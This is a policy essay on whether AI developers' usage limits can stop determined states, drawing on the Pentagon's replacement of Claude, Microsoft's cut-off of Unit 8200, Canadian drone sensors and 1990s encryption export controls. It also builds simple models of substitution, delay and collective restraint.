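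China has plenty of trained people, but American companies can outbid its developers for the best of them. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for prices, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The new American rules don't directly address staff. The June export order, which also covered Anthropic's noncitizen staff, may have given some foreign researchers a reason to go home, but the department soon lifted it.

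Electricity is a minor constraint on China's AI programmes. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that the country has spare grid capacity and the political will to build data centres quickly. Export controls on chips don't remove that advantage, although a programme forced to use less efficient chips would need more electricity for the same work.

Chips are the tightest limit, and they restrict running models as well as training them. Moonshot apologised for how slowly Kimi K2 ran after releasing it in July 2025. An army at war might need thousands of copies working at once, so a state could have an adequate model but too few chips to run it for most of its staff.

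Chinese companies had been getting round the chip controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for large rentals. GSMinfo gives the threshold as the equivalent of 750 H100 chips. At about 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take five months to repeat R1's training and over four years for a run ten times as large. A rental small enough to need no licence could therefore train a model like R1, which surprised the industry in January 2025, but not a competitive flagship of 2027. VOA reports that operators already providing such services have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, so most of the rule's effect is still to come.

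Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its computing power abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all of that access. If releases came a year apart and each new model was still equally far behind the frontier at launch, the newest one would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add three months to the average lag, or about 3.5 points on Epoch's index.

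Z.ai and DeepSeek have a head start in moving to Chinese hardware because they have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. A Chinese ministry might then have to use a model a year behind the frontier, but no American company or official could cut off its access to that model.

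## Cases in which a state replaced a restricted supplier

The United States' replacement of Claude is the best-documented case of a state giving up a frontier model over the developer's limits. It didn't need to build or distil a model after its dispute with Anthropic, because other American companies had frontier models to sell. Two earlier disputes involved other technology, an Israeli intelligence unit's cloud service and the cameras on Turkish drones, but in both a supplier objected to how a state was using its product and the state found a replacement.

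### How the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out

The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, their dispute began that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform for its staff. The Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

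On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the same clause added to every Department contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would then have encouraged its rivals to ask for one. One official acknowledged to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Department therefore had a reason to refuse an exception even if the two limits blocked little of its work.

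Two incidents made the dispute worse. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a senior official's claim that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and seemed to disapprove. Anthropic denied it. The district court describes a similar incident without naming the operation, and notes that Amodei told the Department before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to the use.

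The other incident was a meeting on December 4, 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Michael described this as a demand for a role in approving operations, though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility.

On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. Amodei refused on February 26. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the wording of the Department's latest offer would have let the Department disregard the limits at will. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's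 technology immediately, but gave six months to those, like the Defense Department, that had built it into their systems. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation a little over an hour later.

The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei what appears to be a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The district court found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk. The draft may have given the Department what it wanted on the two limits, but the Department would still have been signing with a supplier it had just declared unsafe.

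### The change of models

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. The Department also planned to give xAI's Grok access to those networks. Google's Gemini was already on unclassified systems, and Google was negotiating to join the classified networks too. heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reports that agencies could soon buy OpenAI's services for classified and unclassified work through Amazon's cloud.

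Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that installing a different model takes minutes, and quotes a source close to Palantir who called it simple. Security reviews and rebuilding the software around the model take much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. She also warned that staff who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong would keep checking for those mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Accuracy could therefore fall for a while even if the new model was just as good.

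Kahn described the Department's Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent. It summarised information and had no connection to weapons. That probably made it easier to replace than a model that ran other software by itself.

The Department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude fell on September 1. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent). Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved months earlier. If the Department met its new date, the replacement took about seven months, four weeks longer than planned but far less than the 12 to 18 months one contractor had expected certification alone to take. The 90% is Michael's own figure, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests.

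The Department lost little working time because it kept Claude running during the transition, including in operations against Iran. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records Anthropic's objection that the Department was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Most civilian agencies had no transition period. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude and on March 2 told staff to find out what depended on it and what could replace it. The government allowed a delay where a sudden loss would have done the most damage, even though it was calling Claude a security risk.

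Contractors bore some of the cost. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the district court that their members had to re-engineer products to keep defence contracts. No public estimate covers the total cost.

### How far behind the rivals were

In February a senior official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. "Just behind" could mean slightly behind or simply behind, but the second fits better with the official's point about difficulty. The official was talking about government applications, not general ability, and Anthropic already had Claude Gov, its clearance and working connections to Palantir's software.

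In February, no rival model was available on classified networks. Rivals were much closer in general ability, as CAISI's later tests of GPT-5.5 suggest. The Department could close the gap in availability on its own networks through approvals and engineering, without waiting for a rival to train a better model, and by September it had mostly done so.

Michael then claimed that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no test results, and he had an obvious interest in defending the switch. The comparison was probably also unfair to Claude. The Department had ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products in March, so users were presumably comparing the newer ChatGPT with a Claude that was months older.

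Another official, who asked not to be named, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents, connect their own programs or use AI inside their email. Claude would probably have been much slower under the same restrictions, so for this official the software around the model mattered more than the choice between frontier models.

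Michael also called it a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because that supplier could have fallen behind. A department with several models installed can drop any one of them much more easily, so the next developer that wants to keep a limit will have less leverage than Anthropic had.

### Access to Mythos after the exclusion

The government kept dealing with Anthropic over Mythos Preview, the cyber model in which the company's lead was greatest. Anthropic announced the model's release for defensive work on April 7 and then extended access to government partners. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. The district court relies on a declaration by Anthropic for this account. It also cites press reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency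 and NASA had begun deploying it.

If the reports are right, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newest model within weeks after the Department excluded the company. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the talks, but the court noted that the government did not explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

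In May, Michael had told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and fix software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is consistent with CAISI's scores, in which Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was much wider on exploits than on other work. Searching for flaws to fix them also breached neither of Anthropic's limits, so the government could use the model for this without conceding anything.

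### Two rulings under two laws

The district court suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But the court left the Department free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means.

The Department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit could review that designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the April 8 order in which the court refused to suspend it. The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against court supervision of the military's AI supply during a war.

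The same court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority observed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. This confirms that the refused share was above zero but doesn't show how large it was.

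On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

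A win for Anthropic would matter most to contractors who want to use Claude, since the Department could still choose not to buy it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still went public on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer might not survive the same treatment.

### Terms, politics and the decision to leave

The terms for OpenAI's models look much like Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July. According to these principles, OpenAI's contracts with the Department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Department's demand, then added the surveillance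 limits after a backlash from its staff and the public.

If both suppliers refuse the same share of the work, a, the comparison in the break-even formula becomes (1 − a)F against (1 − a)U. The refusals cancel out, so the state should choose the better model. The Department gained freedom only if OpenAI's limits were looser in practice than on paper. Amodei thought they were, and in an internal message reported by the press he called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Department "safety theater". Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

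The two sides also describe Anthropic's limits differently. On November 20 Michael told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. The district court found that Anthropic had agreed to drop everything except its two limits, so Michael may have been describing the terms before the negotiations. The share of the Department's work refused could be large under those older terms and close to zero under Anthropic's final offer.

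Even the ban on fully autonomous weapons may not yet have limited what the Department could do. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote in February that large language models were not ready for such weapons and that Anthropic's limits were reasonable. If no supplier's model can do the forbidden work reliably, the Department would not gain that ability by switching suppliers. It may still have wanted to keep the option of using later models this way, or to decide for itself when a model was ready.

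Claude's limits are a weaker explanation for why civilian agencies stopped using it. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency do not build autonomous weapons, and neither limit is likely to have blocked much of their work. Under the formula, an agency with a refused share near zero has no reason to leave unless another model is at least as good and no more expensive. These agencies left because the president ordered them to. The order makes more sense as punishment, or as a warning to other suppliers, than as a response to what Claude refused. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, but that reasoning does not apply to the Treasury.

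The case also does not show how a state responds when a developer refuses to support aggression, because Anthropic's limits did not cover it. A government that needed a model for an invasion might accept a much weaker substitute than the Department had to accept.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that Israel's military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the material was in a Dutch data centre. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review.

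On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The review relied on Microsoft's own business records because the company does not read what customers store. Microsoft could cut off services it hosted, but it had needed journalists' reporting to learn how the customer was using them.

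The data had apparently been moved by then. The Guardian reported the same day that Unit 8200 had transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to store it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed the plan, so the destination is less certain than the withdrawal.

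If the sources were right, the unit probably lost little storage capability, since Amazon runs a larger cloud business than Microsoft. The effect on its AI work is harder to judge because public accounts don't establish which AI services it lost or what replaced them. Microsoft's seven-week review gave the unit time to leave before the cut-off, much as the six-month transition did for the Defense Department.

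Israel already had another cloud contract, Nimbus, signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Nimbus forbids the two companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their usual terms of service. A state that expects suppliers to object can therefore bargain for continued service before a dispute begins.

### Canadian sensors on Turkish drones

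Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone carried a camera turret made in Ontario by L3Harris Wescam. The turret finds targets and marks them with a laser for the drone's missiles. On October 5, 2020, Canada suspended exports of the turrets to Turkey while it investigated whether Azerbaijan was using them in its war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. It cancelled the export permits in April 2021 after concluding that Turkey had broken its assurances about how the equipment would be used.

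The suspension came about a week into a 44-day war. It had little chance of changing the outcome because the supplier could not control the sensors that Turkey and Azerbaijan already had, just as an AI developer cannot control a copy of its model on a closed network.

Turkey's substitute came from Aselsan, a Turkish defence company. In November 2020, about a month after the suspension, a TB2 fired a missile in a test using Aselsan's CATS turret. One month understates the time Turkey needed, because Aselsan had been developing the turret for years and a factory needs much more time after a successful test to supply a whole fleet. Canada had also given Turkey an earlier warning by restricting arms exports in 2019 after a Turkish offensive in Syria.

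It is unclear how much performance Turkey lost, because no public test compares the two turrets directly. Turkey sought an exception for the Canadian sensors in 2020 while developing its own, which suggests that it considered the Canadian ones better, or at least closer to ready for use. But the Turkish turret did the essential job of guiding a missile to its target. By the time Canada eased its restrictions in January 2024, Turkey no longer needed Canadian sensors to build armed drones.

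### Gap, delay and cost

| Case | Substitute | Capability gap | Delay | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Anthropic, 2026 | Rival frontier models | Small on most tasks, wider on exploits | About seven months, with Claude still running | Rebuilt software, new approvals and retraining; total unknown |
| Israel and Microsoft, 2025 | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | Probably small for storage, unknown for AI | Data moved within days; full recovery time unknown | Unknown |
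| Turkey and Canada, 2020 | Domestic sensor | Unknown, but not disabling | About a month to a test firing, longer for the fleet | Unknown |

How well a state had prepared seems to explain the delays better than how closely its substitute matched the original. The United States had close substitutes but needed months to approve and connect them. Turkey may have had a worse substitute, but could test it within weeks because its development was well advanced. Israel could move its data quickly because it had other places to store it. A state that waits for a dispute before looking for a substitute will probably take much longer.

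Of the three cases, Turkey's is the closest to replacing a frontier model with a weaker domestic one. But guiding a missile to a tank is largely a fixed task, so Turkey's experience is a weaker guide to contested tasks, such as breaking into defended networks.

These cases also make replacing a supplier look easier than it is, because all three states had a substitute available. A state without one might accept the supplier's terms or drop the work, and neither decision would likely be reported.

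## Whether the least constrained adequate model sets the limit

The Defense Department, Unit 8200 and Turkey each lost a supplier's cooperation, and all three seem to have carried on with most of the work. Their experience suggests a general argument that restraint on one AI model can't stop a determined state. It has four premises:

1. The state can obtain a model that will do the task.
2. That model is adequate for the task.
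3. The state will use it when the restrained model refuses.
4. The task does not also depend on the restrained model.

If all four premises are true, the restrained model's refusal does not prevent the state from completing the task. The state may, however, finish later, at greater cost or less well than it would have with the restrained model.

It would be wrong to strengthen the conclusion to say, without qualification, that the least constrained model sets the limit on what a state can do with AI. The least constrained model may be an old, small one that refuses nothing but is too weak for a general staff to plan a campaign with.

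### The effective ceiling

The limit on a task comes from the best model that will do it. For a state s and a task t, let M(s, t) be the set of models that the state can run or rent and that will do the task for it. Let c_m(t) be how well model m does the task. The effective ceiling is then

ceiling(s, t) = the largest c_m(t) among all models m in M(s, t).

A model belongs in the set if it will do this task, whatever else it refuses, or if the state can remove its refusal to do it.

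The table shows success rates, in percent, for three invented models on two tasks. Model A's scores are what it would achieve if it agreed to help.

| | What it refuses | Supply schedule for an invasion | Break-in to an army's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, frontier | Both tasks | 95 | 70 |
| Model B, six months older | Only work on biological weapons | 90 | 40 |
| Model C, three years older | Nothing | 80 | 5 |
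| Standard the state needs | | 75 | 50 |
| Effective ceiling | | 90 | 40 |

Model B sets the ceiling for both tasks, although model C is less constrained. For the supply schedule, C is a fallback. If the state lost access to B, its ceiling would fall from 90 to 80, which is still enough, so no limit on A or B can prevent the schedule. For the break-in, the ceiling of 40 is below the 50 that the state needs, so A's refusal prevents it and C's compliance makes no difference.

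The least constrained model matters if it is the best model that will do the task, or if it is already adequate. Otherwise, another model sets the state's limit.

Restraint can prevent only tasks whose standard is above the ceiling but within the restrained model's reach. In the table, these are break-ins for which the state needs a success rate above 40% but no higher than 70%. If it needs 40% or less, it can use B, and if it needs more than 70%, A would not have been good enough either.

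Many operations require several tasks to all succeed. The state can pick the best compliant model for each task, but the task with the worst result limits the whole operation. If an invasion depends on disabling the enemy's network and that fails, an excellent convoy schedule helps little. A state can also give a task to people, so that a model's refusal doesn't block it.

### Dykes and asteroids

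Economists have studied similar structures in the theory of public goods, which benefit a whole group whoever pays for them. With most such goods, each contribution adds to the total. The Richmond Fed, in an article on asteroid defence, gives cuts in greenhouse gases as an example.

With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what the group gets. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the main example from the 1983 article that introduced the idea, in which the residents of a low island each build a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest one.

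With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so X = max xᵢ. If several countries fire rockets at an approaching asteroid, their survival depends on the best rocket.

The capability a state can apply to a task follows the best-shot rule, because it depends on the most capable model that doesn't refuse. Restraint is closer to the weakest-link rule, because developers can deny a state a task only if every adequate model refuses it. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) combines the two rules in one contest, where the defending group follows the weakest-link rule and the attacking group follows the best-shot rule.

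But the weakest-link rule holds only among adequate models, because a model is a gap in the defences only for the tasks it can do, whereas every stretch of dyke faces the same sea. Model C is a gap for the supply schedule but not for the break-in, which it cannot do. Even among adequate models, the rule gives only whether the state can get help. The best-shot rule fits better overall because it also gives the quality of that help, which matters when a better plan or exploit is worth having.

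Hirshleifer also describes cases between a plain sum and the weakest link. The contributions are ranked from smallest to largest and weighted:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

This is the weakest-link rule if w₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0, and a sum if all the weights are 1. Restraint is probably close to the weakest-link case but not identical to it, because when two of three suppliers refuse a state, the third can charge it more and may have a worse model.

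Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would leave the work to others least often with weakest-link goods and most often with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A simple weakest-link game that Brooks reproduces shows why. Two people can each contribute 1, and each receives 2 if both do. Someone who expects the other to contribute gains 1 by contributing too and nothing by holding back.

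The result is less encouraging for developers who want a common limit than it seems, because a developer can profit from breaking one. Suppose a developer that drops the limit wins a contract worth r. If the other developer keeps the limit, the first gets 1 by keeping it too and r by dropping it, so the limit collapses once r is greater than 1. r also grows as more developers adopt the limit, because the last one without it has no competition for the forbidden work.

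Brooks's objection to the island example applies well here. A resident who worries about a neighbour's low dyke can build a wall around his own land. If two people split a square island down the middle, each has a coast two sides long, and enclosing his half completely takes three sides of wall, or half as much again. A country that fears attack can likewise use frontier models to find and fix the flaws in its own networks. It then depends less on every developer in the world refusing to help its enemy.

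### The chance that somebody agrees

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study groups in which any one member can decide the matter for everybody by acting. In one of their examples, 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and releases them.

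Suppose that an action would do harm, and that each of N members has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues take a case in which an action's true value is −1 and members' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each member has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four members and 82% with ten. The most optimistic member decides for the group, so this can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish.

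For AI, the members are developers and the action is supplying a model for a harmful operation. The comparison is imperfect because the theory assumes that everyone wants the common good, but developers also want revenue, which makes it more likely that one of them agrees. It also assumes that members err independently, but developers hear the same arguments from the same officials and watch one another's contracts, so they may all refuse or all give in.

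The unilateralist's curse also assumes that the outcome is the same whoever acts. This assumption fits worst, because a state gains far more if the developer that agrees has the best model. The curse therefore supports the first premise, that some model will do the task, but has no bearing on whether that model is any good.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should hold back more than their own judgement recommends. In their worked example, a member of a group of two should act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it estimates more than 1. A group can also agree on a common rule. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, and resumed it only after guidelines emerged from a conference in February 1975.

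Frontier developers could agree on a limit in the same way, but it would hold only if everyone with an adequate model joined. That includes companies in rival countries that publish their models' weights, and those companies' governments may want the forbidden work done.

The theory also covers the reverse case, where any one member can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. A single restrained developer has this power only if the fourth premise is false and the state can't do without its model.

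### Where the premises fail

**Obtaining a model.** The first premise is most doubtful for small and poor states, which may lack the chips and staff to run a large model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Public use is only a rough guide to a defence ministry's abilities, but a country where few people use AI probably has few engineers who could install a frontier-sized model on a closed network.

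Such a state can rent chips, hire a contractor or ask a stronger ally to run the model. Each option again depends on an outside party that can refuse, but there are many more contractors and cloud companies than frontier developers, and an ally that wants the operation to succeed won't refuse. The premise probably holds for most states with large armed forces, and for smaller ones with a stronger ally willing to help.

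The second premise, adequacy, can fail for contested tasks, such as breaking into a network whose defenders use frontier models. It is much more likely to hold for tasks with a fixed standard, and for contested tasks where the victim has no frontier model to help.

A government may intend to switch to a less restrained model but be unable to do so in time. The Defense Department needed about seven months to replace Claude, and a short war can be over by then. But a government planning an attack chooses the date, so it can install and test its substitute first. Integration time hinders a state more when the need is sudden, and the country under attack is at least as likely as the attacker to face a sudden need.

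Officials may also refuse work that a model would do. A weaker model needs more people to check and complete its output, so switching to one can add people who might object. Suppose each person has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 23% with five people and 64% with 20. A frontier model's refusal might encourage an officer who already has doubts to object, or leave a record that investigators could find.

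One official's refusal seldom stops an operation, because the government can usually find a replacement. A government set on aggression will also choose staff who agree with it. Reluctant officials are a serious obstacle mainly when they have rare skills or when many refuse together. That obstacle will shrink as unrestricted models improve and need fewer people to support them.

**Independence from the restrained model.** A state may use the restrained model for permitted parts of an operation and a substitute for the rest. If the developer hosts the model and learns what the permitted work is for, it can withdraw help with that work too, and the state then needs an adequate substitute for every part of the operation. The developer can't withdraw a copy running on a closed network. The fourth premise therefore fails mostly for states that rely on hosted models, and a careful state would move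 the whole operation to models it controls before starting.

### Withheld and permissive frontier models

Restrained frontier models may improve faster than the models that will do the forbidden work. A state could still do everything it could before, but restraint would prevent more tasks. If model A's successor could break into the network 90% of the time and model B stayed at 40%, the successor's refusal would prevent break-ins that need a success rate between 40% and 90%.

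Developers could widen this range by withholding their best models from everyone. But a withheld model would help the victim only if developers shared it with defenders. Spies could also steal the model, or the developer's own government could demand it.

A single frontier developer with permissive terms has the opposite effect. Suppose a fourth model, from a rival company, breaks into the network 68% of the time and its developer allows the use. The highest success rate available to the state rises from 40% to 68%, well above the 50% it needs. Because of A's refusal, the state now loses two percentage points and the time it takes to sign a contract and install the rival's model.

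This is close to what happened in the United States, where xAI had accepted all lawful uses before the Defense Department excluded Anthropic. A government in that position needs only one developer near the frontier to agree, so how much the average developer restrains its models hardly matters.

Unlike published weights, which any state with the means can run, a permissive contract raises the limit only for the customer that signs it. An American company that lets the Pentagon use its model as it likes is unlikely to offer China the same terms, and the US government would probably forbid it. A permissive contract also doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model, so the supplier may have to retrain it before it is much use to soldiers.

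A developer can also restrict uses it once permitted, as OpenAI did when it added limits on surveillance after a backlash. A state that wanted to be sure of retaining those uses would therefore keep a copy of the permissive model.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which foreign companies also made, because terrorists, criminals and hostile states could use it to hide their communications. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Export versions of American web browsers had 40-bit keys. Strong products used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possibilities.

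*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms. The first premise was true, since a foreign buyer could choose among dozens of suppliers that American law did not reach.

The survey is weaker evidence that the foreign products were adequate. Hoffman and colleagues bought or downloaded several products and judged foreign and American ones to be of comparable quality on average, but they gave no test results. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work. Hoffman and colleagues also summarise a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which warned that some foreign products might be less secure than their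 labels claimed, and buyers had no way to check.

Some customers did switch. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, according to a presidential advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Yet American software dominated world markets, according to the 1996 study, evidently because most people used whatever came with their computer.

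Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that sent a 40-bit browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption. The bank's customers kept their American browser and added only the strong encryption that American law had removed. A state that uses a restrained model for most of its work and a substitute for the rest does much the same thing. American companies also avoided the limits by buying foreign encryption firms and leaving the experts abroad, where export rules were looser.

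The controls probably still had an effect. The 1996 study noted that they may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. This would have slowed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users, but done little to stop a bank or government from obtaining it.

The government announced looser rules for encryption exports on September 16, 1999, three months after the survey appeared. Congress took no further action on the encryption bills it had been considering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Regulations of January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to non-government customers after a technical review, except in embargoed countries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*. Companies could also sell standard retail products to foreign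 governments. In October 2000 the government dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, the project's web page, says the survey "arguably" led to these changes. The timing fits, but the government had already begun to loosen the rules. In December 1998 the United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed to stop controlling products with keys of 56 bits or less. The United States made the October 2000 changes to match new European rules. President Clinton had also exempted encryption from the foreign-availability test in 1996, so no count of foreign products could have compelled him to loosen the controls. The survey probably strengthened industry's case for looser rules, which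 was already succeeding.

The Bureau of Export Administration maintained that export controls on encryption could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. It kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies, but seldom blocked one. In the 2000 fiscal year it approved 842 licence applications worth about $1.9 billion and denied nine worth about $3 million.

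The encryption precedent supports the argument about AI, but mainly for fixed tasks. Once nobody can break a cipher, a stronger one adds almost nothing, so American companies could not pull ahead by improving theirs. Foreign designers were not behind anyway, and submitted ten of the 15 candidates for the US government's next encryption standard. Ciphers also run on any computer, while large models need expensive chips. A state that wants an AI model to translate intercepts is in much the same position as a German bank in 1998, but one that wants a model to break into a defended network has to keep up with an opponent who is also improving.

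### The length of the delay

If the four premises hold, restraint delays a task until the state has an adequate model that will do it. The delay is

delay(s, t) = (date the substitute is ready) − (date the restrained model would have been ready),

where "ready" means adequate for the task and installed.

For the supply schedule in the invented example, model B was adequate before model A existed, so A's refusal causes no delay. For the break-in, the delay depends partly on how quickly a state can put a replacement into use. Suppose A could have been in use by February, and a compliant model reaches the required standard in July. A state with a trained team installs it in a month and starts in August, six months late. A state that needs ten months to find chips and staff starts the following May, 15 months late.

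If defenders keep improving, less restrained models may never become good enough for the task. Developers' restraint then prevents the task for as long as it lasts and the defenders stay ahead. Even if the capability required is fixed, a delay can prevent the task if the opportunity passes, for example because the victim has joined an alliance or the government has lost power.

A state usually can't know in advance how long it will wait for a substitute. Commey's model assumes that an actor finds one at a constant yearly rate λ, so the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). At the illustrative rate of 0.95 for well-resourced adversaries, that probability is 39% after one year and 15% after two. At an invented rate of 0.2 for a poorer state, it is 82% after one year and 67% after two.

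Restraint can delay the victim as well as the attacker. Commey shows that withholding a model from everyone gives adversaries an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If ordinary defenders find substitutes at the illustrative rate of 0.70, 50% would still have none after a year, compared with 39% of adversaries. A ban on all military use could put an invaded country at this disadvantage, whereas a limit on aggression alone would delay only the invader.

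The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose they have the frontier model and finish installing their protection at a constant yearly rate μ. If the two sides' times are independent, the probability that the defenders finish before the attacker has a substitute is μ / (μ + λ). With an average installation time of six months (μ = 2), they finish first 68% of the time against the well-resourced adversary and 91% of the time against the poorer state. With an average of two years, the figures fall to 34% and 71%.
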